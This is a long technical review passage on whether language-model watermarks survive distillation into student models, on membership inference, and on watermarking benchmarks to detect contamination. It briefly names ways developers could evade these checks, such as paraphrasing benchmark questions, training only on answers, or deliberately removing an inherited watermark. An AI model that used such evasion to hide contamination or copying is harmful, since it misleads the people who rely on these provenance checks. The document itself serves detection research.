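Sander and colleagues used Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher. They prompted it with an instruction and three examples to write 20 new pairs of instructions and answers at a time. They repeated this until 100,000 pairs remained after removing unfinished answers and near-duplicates. They made one version of this dataset without a watermark and one with a green list, using δ = 3, γ = 0.25 and *k* = 2. At these settings, the ordinary detector reaches a *p*-value of 10⁻⁶ with about 100 tokens of the teacher's text.

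They then mixed the two versions into six training sets of equal size, with 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the pairs watermarked. For the student, they chose Llama-1-7B, an older Meta model, because it had trained on different data from the teacher. This kept similarities due to a shared origin from being mistaken for traces of the watermark. They trained each student on its set for three passes. The watermark made little difference to the students' benchmark scores.

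The tests scored about 225,000 predictions with open access. With closed access, they scored about 600,000 tokens, which remained after filtering and de-duplication from about 1.5 million that the student wrote. Sander and colleagues report these results:

| Access to the student | Type of test | Share of training data watermarked | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | supervised | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
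| Closed | supervised | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open | unsupervised | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Closed | unsupervised | about 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The 10⁻³⁰ result applies to a tester who has both the student's probabilities and the exact text the student trained on. A tester with neither needs about ten times as much watermarked text in the training set to reach a far weaker result.

The traces are tiny. Of 225,000 predictions, 56,250 should be green by chance. About 880 more, which raise the green share from 25% to 25.4%, give a *p*-value of 10⁻⁵.

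Partial knowledge of the training data also helps. With open access and a 5% marked share, the *p*-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when the developer had used 10% of the text the tester held, about 10⁻¹⁶ at 5%, 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 1% and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.1%. The evidence weakens only slowly at the low end because even text outside the student's training data shares windows with text in it.

These figures are averages of log *p*, mostly over ten runs on different text, and single runs vary a good deal. In a separate comparison with closed access and a 10% marked share, the unsupervised test averaged about 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the weakest of the ten runs gave 0.004, which is hardly enough for a provider to accuse anyone. All ten runs tested the same student, so they don't show how much the trace would vary if Sander and colleagues trained the student again. They also warn that 5% is not a universal threshold, since the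 threshold depends on the watermark and the training method.

A closed-access test of this size takes around 10,000 queries, which the developer might notice or block. With open access, the test gives stronger evidence from fewer tokens. When 10% of the training text was watermarked and 250,000 tokens were scored, the unsupervised test gave an average p-value of 10⁻¹² with open access and 10⁻³ with closed access.

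### How far to trust the *p*-values

The argument that the test is valid assumes the colours are random, but a provider uses one fixed key. If that key happens to colour ordinary text green slightly too often, a test that scores a million tokens can raise a false alarm. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a key that raises the green share of unmarked text from 50% to 50.5%, or only one extra green token in a 200-token passage.

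To avoid a biased key, Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one whose *p*-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. They compared the keys on 100 passages of about 200 tokens each, then checked their choices on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents averaging 715 tokens. That is adequate for a detector that judges one document at a time. But the 100 passages total only about 20,000 tokens, and in a sample that size chance alone moves the green share by about 0.35 percentage points, so the first comparison could easily miss a bias of half a point. Someone who plans to score a million tokens from a student model needs to check the key on clean models at that scale.

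Sander and colleagues checked the test in 2024 on a clean student. They ran 24 open-access tests with different watermark settings, scoring more than 1.5 million tokens in each, and the *p*-values averaged just under 0.5. They suspect the average was slightly low because some dependence remains between overlapping sequences of tokens. The test could still be unreliable for other models or keys, since all the runs used the same student and key.

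The test also assumes that the watermark acts on one token at a time. WaterMax instead has the model write several ordinary drafts of each short stretch of text and keeps the one with the most green tokens. When the 2025 team ran the reading mode on about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text, a model with no exposure to the watermark got a *p*-value of 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 on green-list text. WaterMax selects passages in which the natural next word is green, and any good language model will tend to predict those words. A provider that uses WaterMax therefore can't treat green predictions as evidence that a model was trained on its text.

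A tester can also compare the suspect with real clean models instead of relying on theory. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses Sander and colleagues' definition but takes the null distribution from models that did not train on the marked data. A tester can catch a bad key or an unsuitable watermark this way, provided that the clean models resemble the suspect. But the number of clean models limits the strength of the evidence. If a suspect scores higher than all 99 clean models, the *p*-value is 0.01, and reaching 10⁻⁵ would take about 100,000 clean models.

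### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for signs that a model was trained on particular unmarked data. It usually relies on models predicting text they were trained on better than other text. A provider could use it without having watermarked anything beforehand.

Sander and colleagues compared their own test with membership inference, assuming the tester had open access to the student and had stored the teacher's outputs. They cut the outputs into passages of 256 tokens and measured how well the student predicted each one, adjusting for how compressible the passage was because simple text is easier to predict. They then compared the results with those for new text from the same teacher, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the stored text was exactly what the student had trained on, this method also gave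 *p*-values around 10⁻³⁰. The *p*-value stayed below 10⁻⁵ as long as the developer had used more than about 2% of the stored text. Below that, the training passages were too small a share of the stored text to detect, and with no knowledge of the training data the method was no better than guessing. It also doesn't work with closed access, because it needs the student's probabilities.

That comparison favored membership inference more than most real disputes would, because the provider could have the teacher generate as much fresh text of the same kind as it wanted. The owner of a newspaper archive can't do this. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that without a fair comparison nobody can say how often such a test wrongly concludes that a model was trained on a text. To measure this false-alarm rate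 for a given article, one would have to train the model many times without the article and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training if they did.

Researchers usually test the same model on other articles it can't have seen, such as ones published after its training ended, instead of testing other models trained without the original article. Newer articles differ in their subjects and wording, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues show that this method can fail even without such differences. For example, if half of all models trained without a certain article predicted it perfectly by chance, but none did so for any other article, the true false-alarm rate for that article would be 50%, while a test on other articles would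 put it at zero.

Unpublished drafts make a closer comparison, but they are also flawed because people quote and discuss articles after publication. A model may learn an article's content from that text without training on the article itself.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. It used OLMo 2, a family of models whose complete training data is public, and made the comparison fair by matching training texts with similar texts from outside that data. The best method scored 0.68, meaning it had a 68% chance of ranking a random training text above a random outside one, where guessing would score 0.5. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the scores of some methods moved by up to 0.42, so a biased comparison can affect a score more than the training itself does.

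A weak signal per text can still be useful when combined over many texts, just as the watermark's even weaker signal per token becomes convincing over many tokens. But if the comparison is unfair, adding texts increases the bias along with the signal. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) designed an add-on for existing methods that limits the expected share of false accusations among all flagged items. They, too, describe the model's unknown behaviour on data outside its training set as a main obstacle.

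Zhang and colleagues accept watermarks as a sound alternative, along with adding random content to the data and extracting long passages from the model word for word. Random additions show most clearly why a key helps. Suppose a publisher puts a random nine-digit number in an article and later ranks all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. A model that never saw the article has at most a one-in-a-million chance of placing the true number among the top 1,000. The publisher can work this out without training any models because it drew the number at random. A randomly drawn watermark key allows the same kind of calculation for a whole body of text.

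### Earlier word-substitution marks

Some earlier schemes did mark text on purpose but lacked this protection. In two papers from 2022, Xuanli He and colleagues had the provider replace certain words with chosen synonyms and later look for an unusual number of those synonyms in a suspect's output. Their test assumes a fixed rate for each synonym in natural text. When Sander and colleagues ran the published code on instructions and answers without any mark, the *p*-values fell as the amount of text grew:

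| Lines of unmarked text | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The real rate of a synonym depends on the subject and style of the text. The difference between the real and assumed rates is too small to distinguish from random variation in ten lines, but in a thousand it produces a test result that looks like near-certain proof of copying. A green list with *k* = 2 is much less exposed to this error because it changes with every window.

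In 2023, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced a watermark designed to deter distillation. According to Sander and colleagues, its detection works only when the tester has text from the student model's training data, and it relies on a threshold set by experiment instead of a *p*-value with a known error rate.

### What a positive result proves

A very low *p*-value from a valid test is strong evidence that the student trained on text carrying the key's pattern, but it doesn't show whether the developer intended this. Sander and colleagues note that crowd workers use ChatGPT for tasks they are paid to do themselves, so a developer can pay for human writing and unknowingly receive a chatbot's output. Watermarked text can also come from public datasets or web pages.

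A positive test also doesn't show that the student learned from the teacher directly. In Sablayrolles and colleagues' image experiments, a network trained only on another network's outputs still carried the mark. If text watermarks persist in the same way, a developer could inherit a provider's pattern by distilling a third company's model, without using the provider's model.

A positive test doesn't identify which dataset the student was trained on, unless that dataset has its own key. The unsupervised tests come out positive on passages the student never saw, because other text with the same key taught it the same preferences. A positive test on one set of stored answers could therefore result from training on a different set. To trace a leak to one customer, a provider would need a separate key for each customer or a watermark that encodes an identifying message. Sander and colleagues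 could partly recover such messages from a student, with more errors for longer messages.

A *p*-value doesn't measure how much marked text the student used. In the experiments, a 1% share tested with better access produced far stronger evidence than a 10% share tested with worse access. A *p*-value also isn't the probability that the developer is innocent, because that probability depends on the other evidence and on how many models the provider has tested. A provider that tests 1,000 clean models at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ has about a 1% chance of flagging at least one of them.

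A negative result proves even less. A tester with closed access and no knowledge of the training data could easily miss a student trained on about 1,000 of the teacher's watermarked answers if they made up 1% of its training set.

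## What makes the inherited trace stronger or weaker

Testers can detect a teacher's watermark in a single page of text from some student models, but find no trace of it in a million tokens from others, even though the teachers' text was clearly marked. Much of the difference comes from the length of the watermark window. The developer's training settings also matter, and so does the tester's choice of text, which helps to explain two recent results that seem contradictory.

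### The watermark window

In 2024, Sander and colleagues varied the window size *k* while keeping the teacher's text about equally easy to detect. The teacher continued the openings of English Wikipedia articles, and the student trained on these watermarked continuations for 1,000 steps. The trace in the student's own writing weakened as the window grew. Over 30,000 tokens, the green list gave a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ at *k* = 1, 10⁻¹⁰ at *k* = 2 and 0.04 at *k* = 4, while Gumbel-max gave 10⁻⁴⁷, 10⁻¹⁸ and 0.002.

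Gu and colleagues trained their students on about ten times as much text, 164 million tokens, and looked for the watermark in single passages of 200 tokens. The table gives their median *p*-values for students trained on text. The last column shows the student's *z*-score as a share of the teacher's, with both *z*-scores calculated from the *p*-values.

| Watermark | Teacher's *p*-value | Student's *p*-value | Share of *z* inherited |
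|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, *k* = 0, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% |
| Green list, *k* = 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 56% |
| Green list, *k* = 1, δ = 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 48% |
| Green list, *k* = 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 15% |
| Gumbel-max, *k* = 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 46% |
| Gumbel-max, *k* = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 | 14% |
| Gumbel-max, *k* = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 | 3% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that strongly distorting watermarks are easy to learn and subtle ones are hard, but the effect depends on whether a watermark is subtle because its boost is small or because its window is long. Halving the boost from δ = 2 to δ = 1 weakened the student's trace, but it weakened the teacher's watermark almost as much, so the student still inherited about half of the teacher's score. A longer window did not weaken the teacher's watermark, but the student inherited much less of it.

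More training can partly make up for a long window. Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training from 5 million to 164 million tokens for one setting of each watermark. Even 5 million tokens left a slight trace, and it kept getting stronger with more training, with no sign of levelling off.

Gu and colleagues also tested a scheme by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues that has no window. It takes its pseudorandom numbers from a long fixed sequence, one for each position in the response, and can start each response at a different point in the sequence. With a single starting point, students learned it easily. With 256 possible starting points, students trained on text still had a median *p*-value of 10⁻⁴, the lowest the detector could return, compared with 0.08 for students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because each watermarked text follows the sequence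 from one starting point throughout, while the ordinary web text used to train students on the teacher's probabilities contains no information about starting points.

### Training settings

Sander and colleagues also varied the training. They trained these students only on watermarked instructions and answers, with a green list at *k* = 2. They then tested the students with open access, using fresh text from the teacher and scoring 10,000 predictions.

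| Change from the main setup | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| No change | 10⁻³² |
| Learning rate 5 times higher | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| One pass through the data instead of three | 10⁻²¹ |
| Four passes | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Q-LoRA instead of full training | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Student with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion | 10⁻³³ |
| Teacher with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion | 10⁻³¹ |
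| Teacher with 65 billion parameters | 10⁻³² |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Q-LoRA reduces the memory needed to adapt a model by compressing the original parameters, freezing them and training only small added matrices, called adapters. Sander and colleagues say that, overall, the trace is easier to detect the more closely the student fits its training data.

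The *p*-values make these differences look larger than they are. By the binomial formula, about 30% of the student's predictions were green in the main setup, compared with 25% by chance. The highest learning rate raised the share to about 32%. Q-LoRA lowered it to about 28%, so using adapters weakens the trace but doesn't eliminate it.

Model size made almost no difference in these tests. Gu and colleagues found much the same when they replaced their 7-billion-parameter student with Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model that splits text into different tokens. For a green list with *k* = 1, the median *p*-value rose only from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. A preference for certain words evidently survives when the student splits them into different tokens, even though the watermark assigns colours to the teacher's tokens.

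### The training text and the test text

The trace is much weaker when the tester prompts the student with text unlike the watermarked text it was trained on. Sander and colleagues had a student trained on watermarked English continue Wikipedia articles in several languages, and scored 250,000 tokens in each. The *p*-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English and ranged from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.008 in four other languages. Some trace remained in those languages, probably because names, numbers and punctuation produce the same token windows in many languages.

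A change of subject within English can also weaken the trace. For Gumbel-max with *k* = 2, Gu and colleagues' student had a median *p*-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on news, but only 2 × 10⁻⁷ on Wikipedia articles and 6 × 10⁻⁷ on scientific papers. The trace from the fixed green list (*k* = 0) didn't weaken, presumably because a preference that ignores the preceding words applies to any subject. It was as strong on Wikipedia as on news, and stronger on scientific papers.

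The unmarked part of the training set also affects the strength of the trace. Sander and colleagues watermarked 10% of the training data and filled the rest with either unmarked text from the same teacher or human writing. The trace was easier to detect with human writing (*p* = 10⁻³²) than with the teacher's text (*p* = 10⁻¹⁵). The researchers suggest that human writing shares fewer word sequences with the watermarked examples. Unmarked text from the teacher contains many of the same sequences without the watermark's preferences, so training on it moves the student back towards neutral choices. Most of their main experiments used unmarked text from the teacher, so those results may understate the trace in a student whose other data is human.

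### Two results at *k* = 3

The TextSeal experiments give the clearest evidence that a student can inherit a watermark with a longer window. Sander and colleagues tested three distortion-free watermarks at *k* = 3: Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text. The 14-billion-parameter teacher attempted the same 5,000 mathematics problems with each watermark. They kept only the solutions in which the teacher finished its reasoning, gave an answer in the required form that matched the reference, and did not repeat long passages.

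This left about 2,400 solutions each for TextSeal, SynthID-Text and an unmarked control. Only 1,991 remained for Gumbel-max, and they were shorter on average, because its deterministic choices had caused the teacher to get stuck in loops more often. A new copy of the 3-billion-parameter student then trained on each set for three passes, using adapters without Q-LoRA's compression.

The testers had open access to the students and ran the reading mode on the same solutions the students had trained on, scoring 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions per student. The *p*-values were about 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max, 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text.

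The paper reports inconsistent figures for TextSeal. The 10⁻¹¹⁰ mentioned earlier, from a comparison of scoring methods, appears to be for the same student and token weighting as the other value. Either value is overwhelming evidence of a trace, but the discrepancy makes it hard to rank the watermarks by these numbers. The TextSeal student also had more training text than the Gumbel-max student, and its test gave extra weight to high-entropy tokens. When Sander and colleagues gave all the students equal amounts of training text, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

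Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found no trace at the same window size. (They count the current token as part of the window, so their *n* = 4 is *k* = 3.) They trained a student, Llama-7B, on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers written by the teacher, GLM-4-9B-chat. They then had the student continue unrelated web pages and checked a million tokens of its output for the watermark.

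At *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, both watermarks left very strong traces, with *p*-values that had hundreds or thousands of zeros after the decimal point. At *k* = 2, the green-list trace was still detectable, with a median *p*-value of 2 × 10⁻²³, but the SynthID-Text trace was not, with a median of 0.58. At *k* = 3, neither trace was detectable, and the medians were 0.14 for the green list and 0.64 for SynthID-Text.

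The studies are easier to compare by how much student text a tester would need to reach *z* = 4. The estimates below are calculated from the published *p*-values for green lists, assuming that *z* grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

| Window | Gu and colleagues | Sander and colleagues (2024) | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 50 | not tested | 130 |
| *k* = 1 | 140 | 2,500 | 1,400 |
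| *k* = 2 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 160,000 |
| *k* = 3 | not tested | not tested | 14 million, if there is a trace |
| *k* = 4 | not tested | 160,000 | not tested |

The numbers are rough because the studies differ in watermark strength and amount of training. Gu and colleagues' detector also counts repeated window-token pairs every time they occur, which can make their traces look stronger. Even so, the last two columns show that Pan and colleagues needed somewhat less text than Sander and colleagues at *k* = 1, but more than ten times as much at *k* = 2.

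The choice of prompts could explain this. Sander and colleagues prompted their student with openings of Wikipedia articles, as in training. Pan and colleagues trained their student on questions and answers but had it continue web pages. A one-token window such as "the" occurs in any kind of text, but many two-token windows found in one kind are rare in another.

Pan and colleagues' other measurements support this explanation. The student clearly favored the watermark's tokens after windows that were common in its training data. After windows that made up less than about one in 20,000, its choices were close to those of an unmarked model. As *k* increased, the student's writing contained fewer common windows and more that had never appeared in training.

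The TextSeal test avoided this problem because every window it scored came from the student's training data. It also used the student's top predictions, which make a slight preference easier to detect, while Pan and colleagues had only the text their student generated.

A rough calculation shows how much the windows could matter. The SynthID-Text result in the TextSeal experiments corresponds to a *z* of about 7.5 over roughly two million predictions. One million would still give a *z* of about 5, so the number of tokens can't explain why Pan and colleagues found nothing. But if only a tenth of the scored tokens followed windows that the student had learned, and the rest added only noise, the *z* would drop to about 0.5. Chance alone produces a score at least that high about three times in ten.

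The two tests also measure different things. A student can memorise that the teacher wrote "hence" at a particular point in a solution. If the watermark had favoured "hence" there, the reading mode counts that memory as part of the trace, even though the student might never show the preference when answering a new question. The TextSeal result is strong evidence that a student was trained on known solutions, but it doesn't show that the student's ordinary writing carries a detectable watermark.

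The negative result for SynthID-Text also calls for some caution, because the test scored clean text too low and may have hidden a small trace. At *k* = 2, a clean student tested on a million tokens had a median *p*-value of 0.987 instead of about 0.5. The student trained on watermarked text had 0.58, which puts its *z*-score about 2 above the clean student's.

So at *k* = 3, a provider that can only chat with a suspected copy, and doesn't know what text the copy was trained on, may find no trace of the watermark even in a very large sample of its replies.

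### Marks built into the model's weights

Anyone who obtains the teacher model's weights can run the model without the watermarks described so far. Some newer methods build the watermark into the weights, so the model produces watermarked text even with an ordinary sampler.

One of these, GaussMark, adds a small amount of random noise ξ to some of the weights, and the noise serves as the secret key. To test a text *y*, the provider works out which changes to those weights would make the text more probable, and checks whether they point in the same direction as the noise:

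ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log *p*(*y*)⟩ / (σ‖∇ log *p*(*y*)‖)

Here *p* is the original model without the noise, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the chosen weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For text written without the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so it can be used directly as a *z*-score.

More noise makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) improve this trade-off with reinforcement learning. The marked model writes texts, and training rewards it for a high ψ while keeping it close to human writing or to a stronger model. They report that the mark becomes almost as easy to detect as strong sampler-based watermarks at similar text quality, and that it withstands the text edits and weight changes they tried. These results are for the marked model itself and don't establish whether a student trained on its text inherits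 the mark.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) directly tested whether a different kind of mark is inherited. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The provider secretly chooses one expert in each of three late layers and trains it to favour a fixed green list. In the two models used for distillation, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a little over a third of tokens pass through at least one of these experts. To test a text, the provider runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the positions where the secret experts were active and checks whether green tokens are unusually common there.

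Each of the two marked models wrote 40,000 passages of 512 tokens, and a Llama-3-8B student trained on each set. The students had no experts, so they could inherit the mark only as a preference for certain words in certain contexts. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector flagged 79% of the OLMoE student's texts and 81% of the DeepSeek student's, compared with 95% and 92% of their teachers' texts. For control students trained on text from the unmarked models, the rates were 1.4% and 1.3%.

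These rates are for individual texts, without access to the student's probabilities or knowledge of its training data. Such strong inheritance fits the pattern for green lists, because this list never changes, much like a watermark with *k* = 0. But the mark also alters the teacher's writing, raising its perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model) by 16% in OLMoE and 13% in DeepSeek.

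A fixed list also makes false alarms harder to control. When clean models always picked their most likely token, the detector flagged up to 5.5% of their texts. As te Lintelo and colleagues point out, a provider that expects such text needs to set the detector's threshold using clean text produced the same way.

### Further training

Developers often train a model in several stages, so a student that has learned the watermark may later train on a lot of unmarked text. Sander and colleagues took a student whose training data was 10% watermarked and trained it again on human-written conversations. For a tester with open access to the student but no knowledge of its training data, the *p*-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The trace's *z*-score fell by about 30%, which a tester could roughly offset by scoring twice as many tokens.

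Gu and colleagues report a much larger loss. They took students that had learned a watermark from the teacher's probabilities and trained them on about 41 million tokens of ordinary web text, a quarter of the amount used to teach the watermark. They conclude that this further training removed the watermark.

The two findings are compatible, because Gu and colleagues looked for the watermark in passages of only 200 tokens. Before further training, their student with a green list at *k* = 1 had a median *z* of about 5.7 per passage. If further training had removed nine-tenths of the trace, the *z* would have fallen to about 0.6, too low to distinguish from unwatermarked text. Scoring 20,000 tokens together would still give a *z* of about 5.7. A watermark can therefore become too weak to identify a student's individual answers but remain detectable in a large sample.

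The mixture-of-experts study followed a similar loss in more detail. After 1,000 steps of training on web text, te Lintelo and colleagues measured how many texts from each marked model their detectors still flagged, again at a threshold meant to flag 1% of innocent texts:

| Type of mark | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Secret experts | 92–95% | 60–66% |
| GaussMark | 86–88% | 37–39% |
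| Green list learned by distillation | 86–90% | 17–19% |

Only the last row describes a watermark that a student learned from a teacher, using Gu and colleagues' method of matching probabilities. This watermark faded the most, but the detector still flagged far more than the 1% of texts expected by chance. The other two rows describe watermarks placed directly in a model's weights, so they don't show how long a student would keep a watermark inherited from such a model.

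All these experiments used ordinary training text. Other work has shown that a developer can deliberately remove an inherited watermark.

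## Watermarked benchmarks as a test for contamination

A provider adds its watermark as its model generates text, but a publisher can also watermark existing text by having a language model rephrase it. Several research groups have tried this on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare their models.

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can leak into the data that developers gather from the web. A model trained on those questions can memorise the answers and score higher without becoming more capable. This is called benchmark contamination, and it can also be deliberate, since developers compete on scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and many models did markedly worse on them than on the originals. A gap like that suggests contamination, but it can't prove that a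 particular model trained on the test, because the new questions may be harder in ways nobody noticed.

### Marking the questions

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, proposed a test that the publisher prepares in advance:

1. The publisher draws a secret key for the benchmark.
2. A language model rewrites each question with a green-list watermark and leaves the answers alone.
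3. The publisher releases only the rewritten questions.
4. Later, a tester with open access feeds these questions to a suspect model in reading mode and counts how many of its top predictions are green.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote the questions, with γ = 0.5, *k* = 2 and a boost δ of up to 4. One original question was an unfinished sentence about what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass. At δ = 4 it became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green.

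Reading mode also picks up a model's memory of particular sentences, which is exactly what the tester is looking for here.

### Exposures, scores and *p*-values

To control the contamination, Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. During the middle half of training, they replaced 4, 8 or 16 ordinary batches with batches of benchmark questions. The questions came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which cover school science, and from a 5,000-question sample of MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. A batch holds about a million tokens and the three benchmarks total about 500,000, so each of these batches had room for roughly two copies of every question. Even 16 of them made up less than 0.2% of the training text.

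The table shows how much each score rose, in percentage points, and the *p*-value of the test at δ = 4.

| Exposures | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3, *p* = 10⁻³ | +3.1, *p* = 0.06 | +5.1, *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5, *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9, *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2, *p* < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, *p* < 10⁻¹² | +24.9, *p* < 10⁻¹² | +23.5, *p* < 10⁻¹² |

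These gains are for test questions in a different template from the one in the training data. When the templates matched, 16 exposures raised the ARC-Easy score by 33 points instead of 18.

The test failed to detect the smallest gain, a three-point inflation of the ARC-Challenge score after four exposures. The *p*-value was 0.06, which is weak evidence of contamination. ARC-Challenge has only 64,000 tokens, compared with 325,000 in the MMLU sample, so the test has fewer tokens to score.

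For a given benchmark, the *p*-value is more closely related to score inflation than to the number of exposures. Models with 1 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters needed 4, 8 and 16 exposures, respectively, to gain about six points on the MMLU sample, and all three then had *p*-values around 10⁻⁵. This relationship does not hold across benchmarks, where eight exposures added about ten points to each score but the *p*-values differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

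Sander and colleagues suggest publishing the *p*-value next to each score as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, but a *p*-value doesn't bound that probability. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 models, only one of which is contaminated, and flags those with *p*-values below 10⁻³. About one clean model will fall below the threshold by chance, so a flagged model has roughly an even chance of being clean.

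Longer windows made contamination easier to detect in this test, the reverse of the usual pattern. With 16 exposures on ARC-Easy, about 53% of the predictions were green whether *k* was 0, 1 or 2. But the tester scores each combination of window and token only once, and a small benchmark has fewer distinct combinations when the window is short. This left 5,000 tokens at *k* = 0, 28,000 at *k* = 1 and 47,000 at *k* = 2, with *p*-values of about 10⁻⁶, 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻³⁹ respectively.

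If a model is closed, only its owner can run the test, and everyone else has to trust the result. The test also loses power when the suspect model and the model that rewrote the benchmark split text into different tokens, because the tester can then score only the positions where the two agree. A developer who wants to cheat can paraphrase the questions before training, or train the model to predict only the answers, so that it never learns the watermarked wording.

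### What rewriting does to the text

A watermarked benchmark is useful only if it still measures what the original measured. Sander and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the original and rewritten questions. Most scores barely changed, even with 80% green tokens, and the models kept their ranking. But the smallest model's score on the MMLU sample rose from 38% to 42%. The rewriting caused this increase, not the watermark, because the score also rose when the questions were rewritten without one. Four points is about as much as the model gained from four exposures, so scores on a rewritten benchmark can't safely be compared with older scores on the original.

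Averages can also hide broken questions. One ARC-Challenge question is about the force needed to double the acceleration produced by a 10-newton force. The 8-billion-parameter model failed to rewrite this question properly, while a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded. However, the larger model puts more probability on its top word choices, so it needed δ = 8 to reach the share of green tokens that the smaller one reached at δ = 2.

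In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions from four benchmarks, then tested five models on the rewritten questions. Scores moved by up to three points in either direction. The models' ranking stayed the same, but on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap between two of them shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. An older kind of watermark, which swaps letters for lookalike characters, did far more damage, cutting one model's TriviaQA score from 53% to 24%.

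They also tried the method on abstracts of research papers. GPT-4 rated 99% of the rewritten abstracts as acceptable or better. When 40 researchers judged rewrites of their own abstracts, only 28 rated them acceptable or better, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major ones. Language models tend to prefer text written by language models, so the researchers' ratings are more reliable.

Fernandez and colleagues studied rephrasing more widely in 2025, on books, encyclopedia articles and code. Gumbel-max gave the best balance of quality and detectability with ordinary sampling. It always gives the same response to the same prompt, which is a drawback in a chatbot but hardly matters when a publisher rewrites each text once. Larger models preserved meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because their word choices had less entropy. Rephrasing long documents worked best in pieces of about 500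 tokens, with the preceding pieces as context. When the model rewrote 4,000 tokens at once, it condensed them to 70% of their length.

A watermarked version of a literary text can lose wordplay and still score high for similarity of meaning. In a passage from *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells the ghost there is "more of gravy than of grave" about it. The watermarked version has "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun, but the passage as a whole scored 0.90 out of 1.

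Code is hard to watermark because the program still has to work. With an 8-billion-parameter model at a high temperature, 71% of the rewritten programs passed their tests, and the detector flagged only 29% of those at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 90% passed and the detector flagged none. Strong watermarks also preserved less of the meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English, though the similarity measure may be less accurate in those languages.

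### Other ways to find leaked data

Rastogi and colleagues use a different test from Sander and colleagues, called STAMP. The publisher makes several watermarked rewrites of each document with different keys, releases one and keeps the others private. A model that never trained on the public version should have about the same perplexity on it as on the private ones. The tester measures the suspect model's perplexity on the public version of each document, subtracts the average for the private versions, and uses a paired *t*-test to judge whether the differences are, on average, further below zero than chance would explain.

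Ordinary membership inference is unreliable because a fair comparison is hard to find, and the private rewrites provide one. Comparing the rewrites with the human originals would not work, because models often favor machine-written text whether or not they trained on it. On most of the datasets, even a simple classifier based only on which words occurred could distinguish originals from rewrites. It could barely distinguish rewrites made with different keys.

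STAMP detected questions that appeared only once in a model's training data. Rastogi and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The *p*-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. With unwatermarked rewrites, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.001. Membership inference on the same data did no better than guessing.

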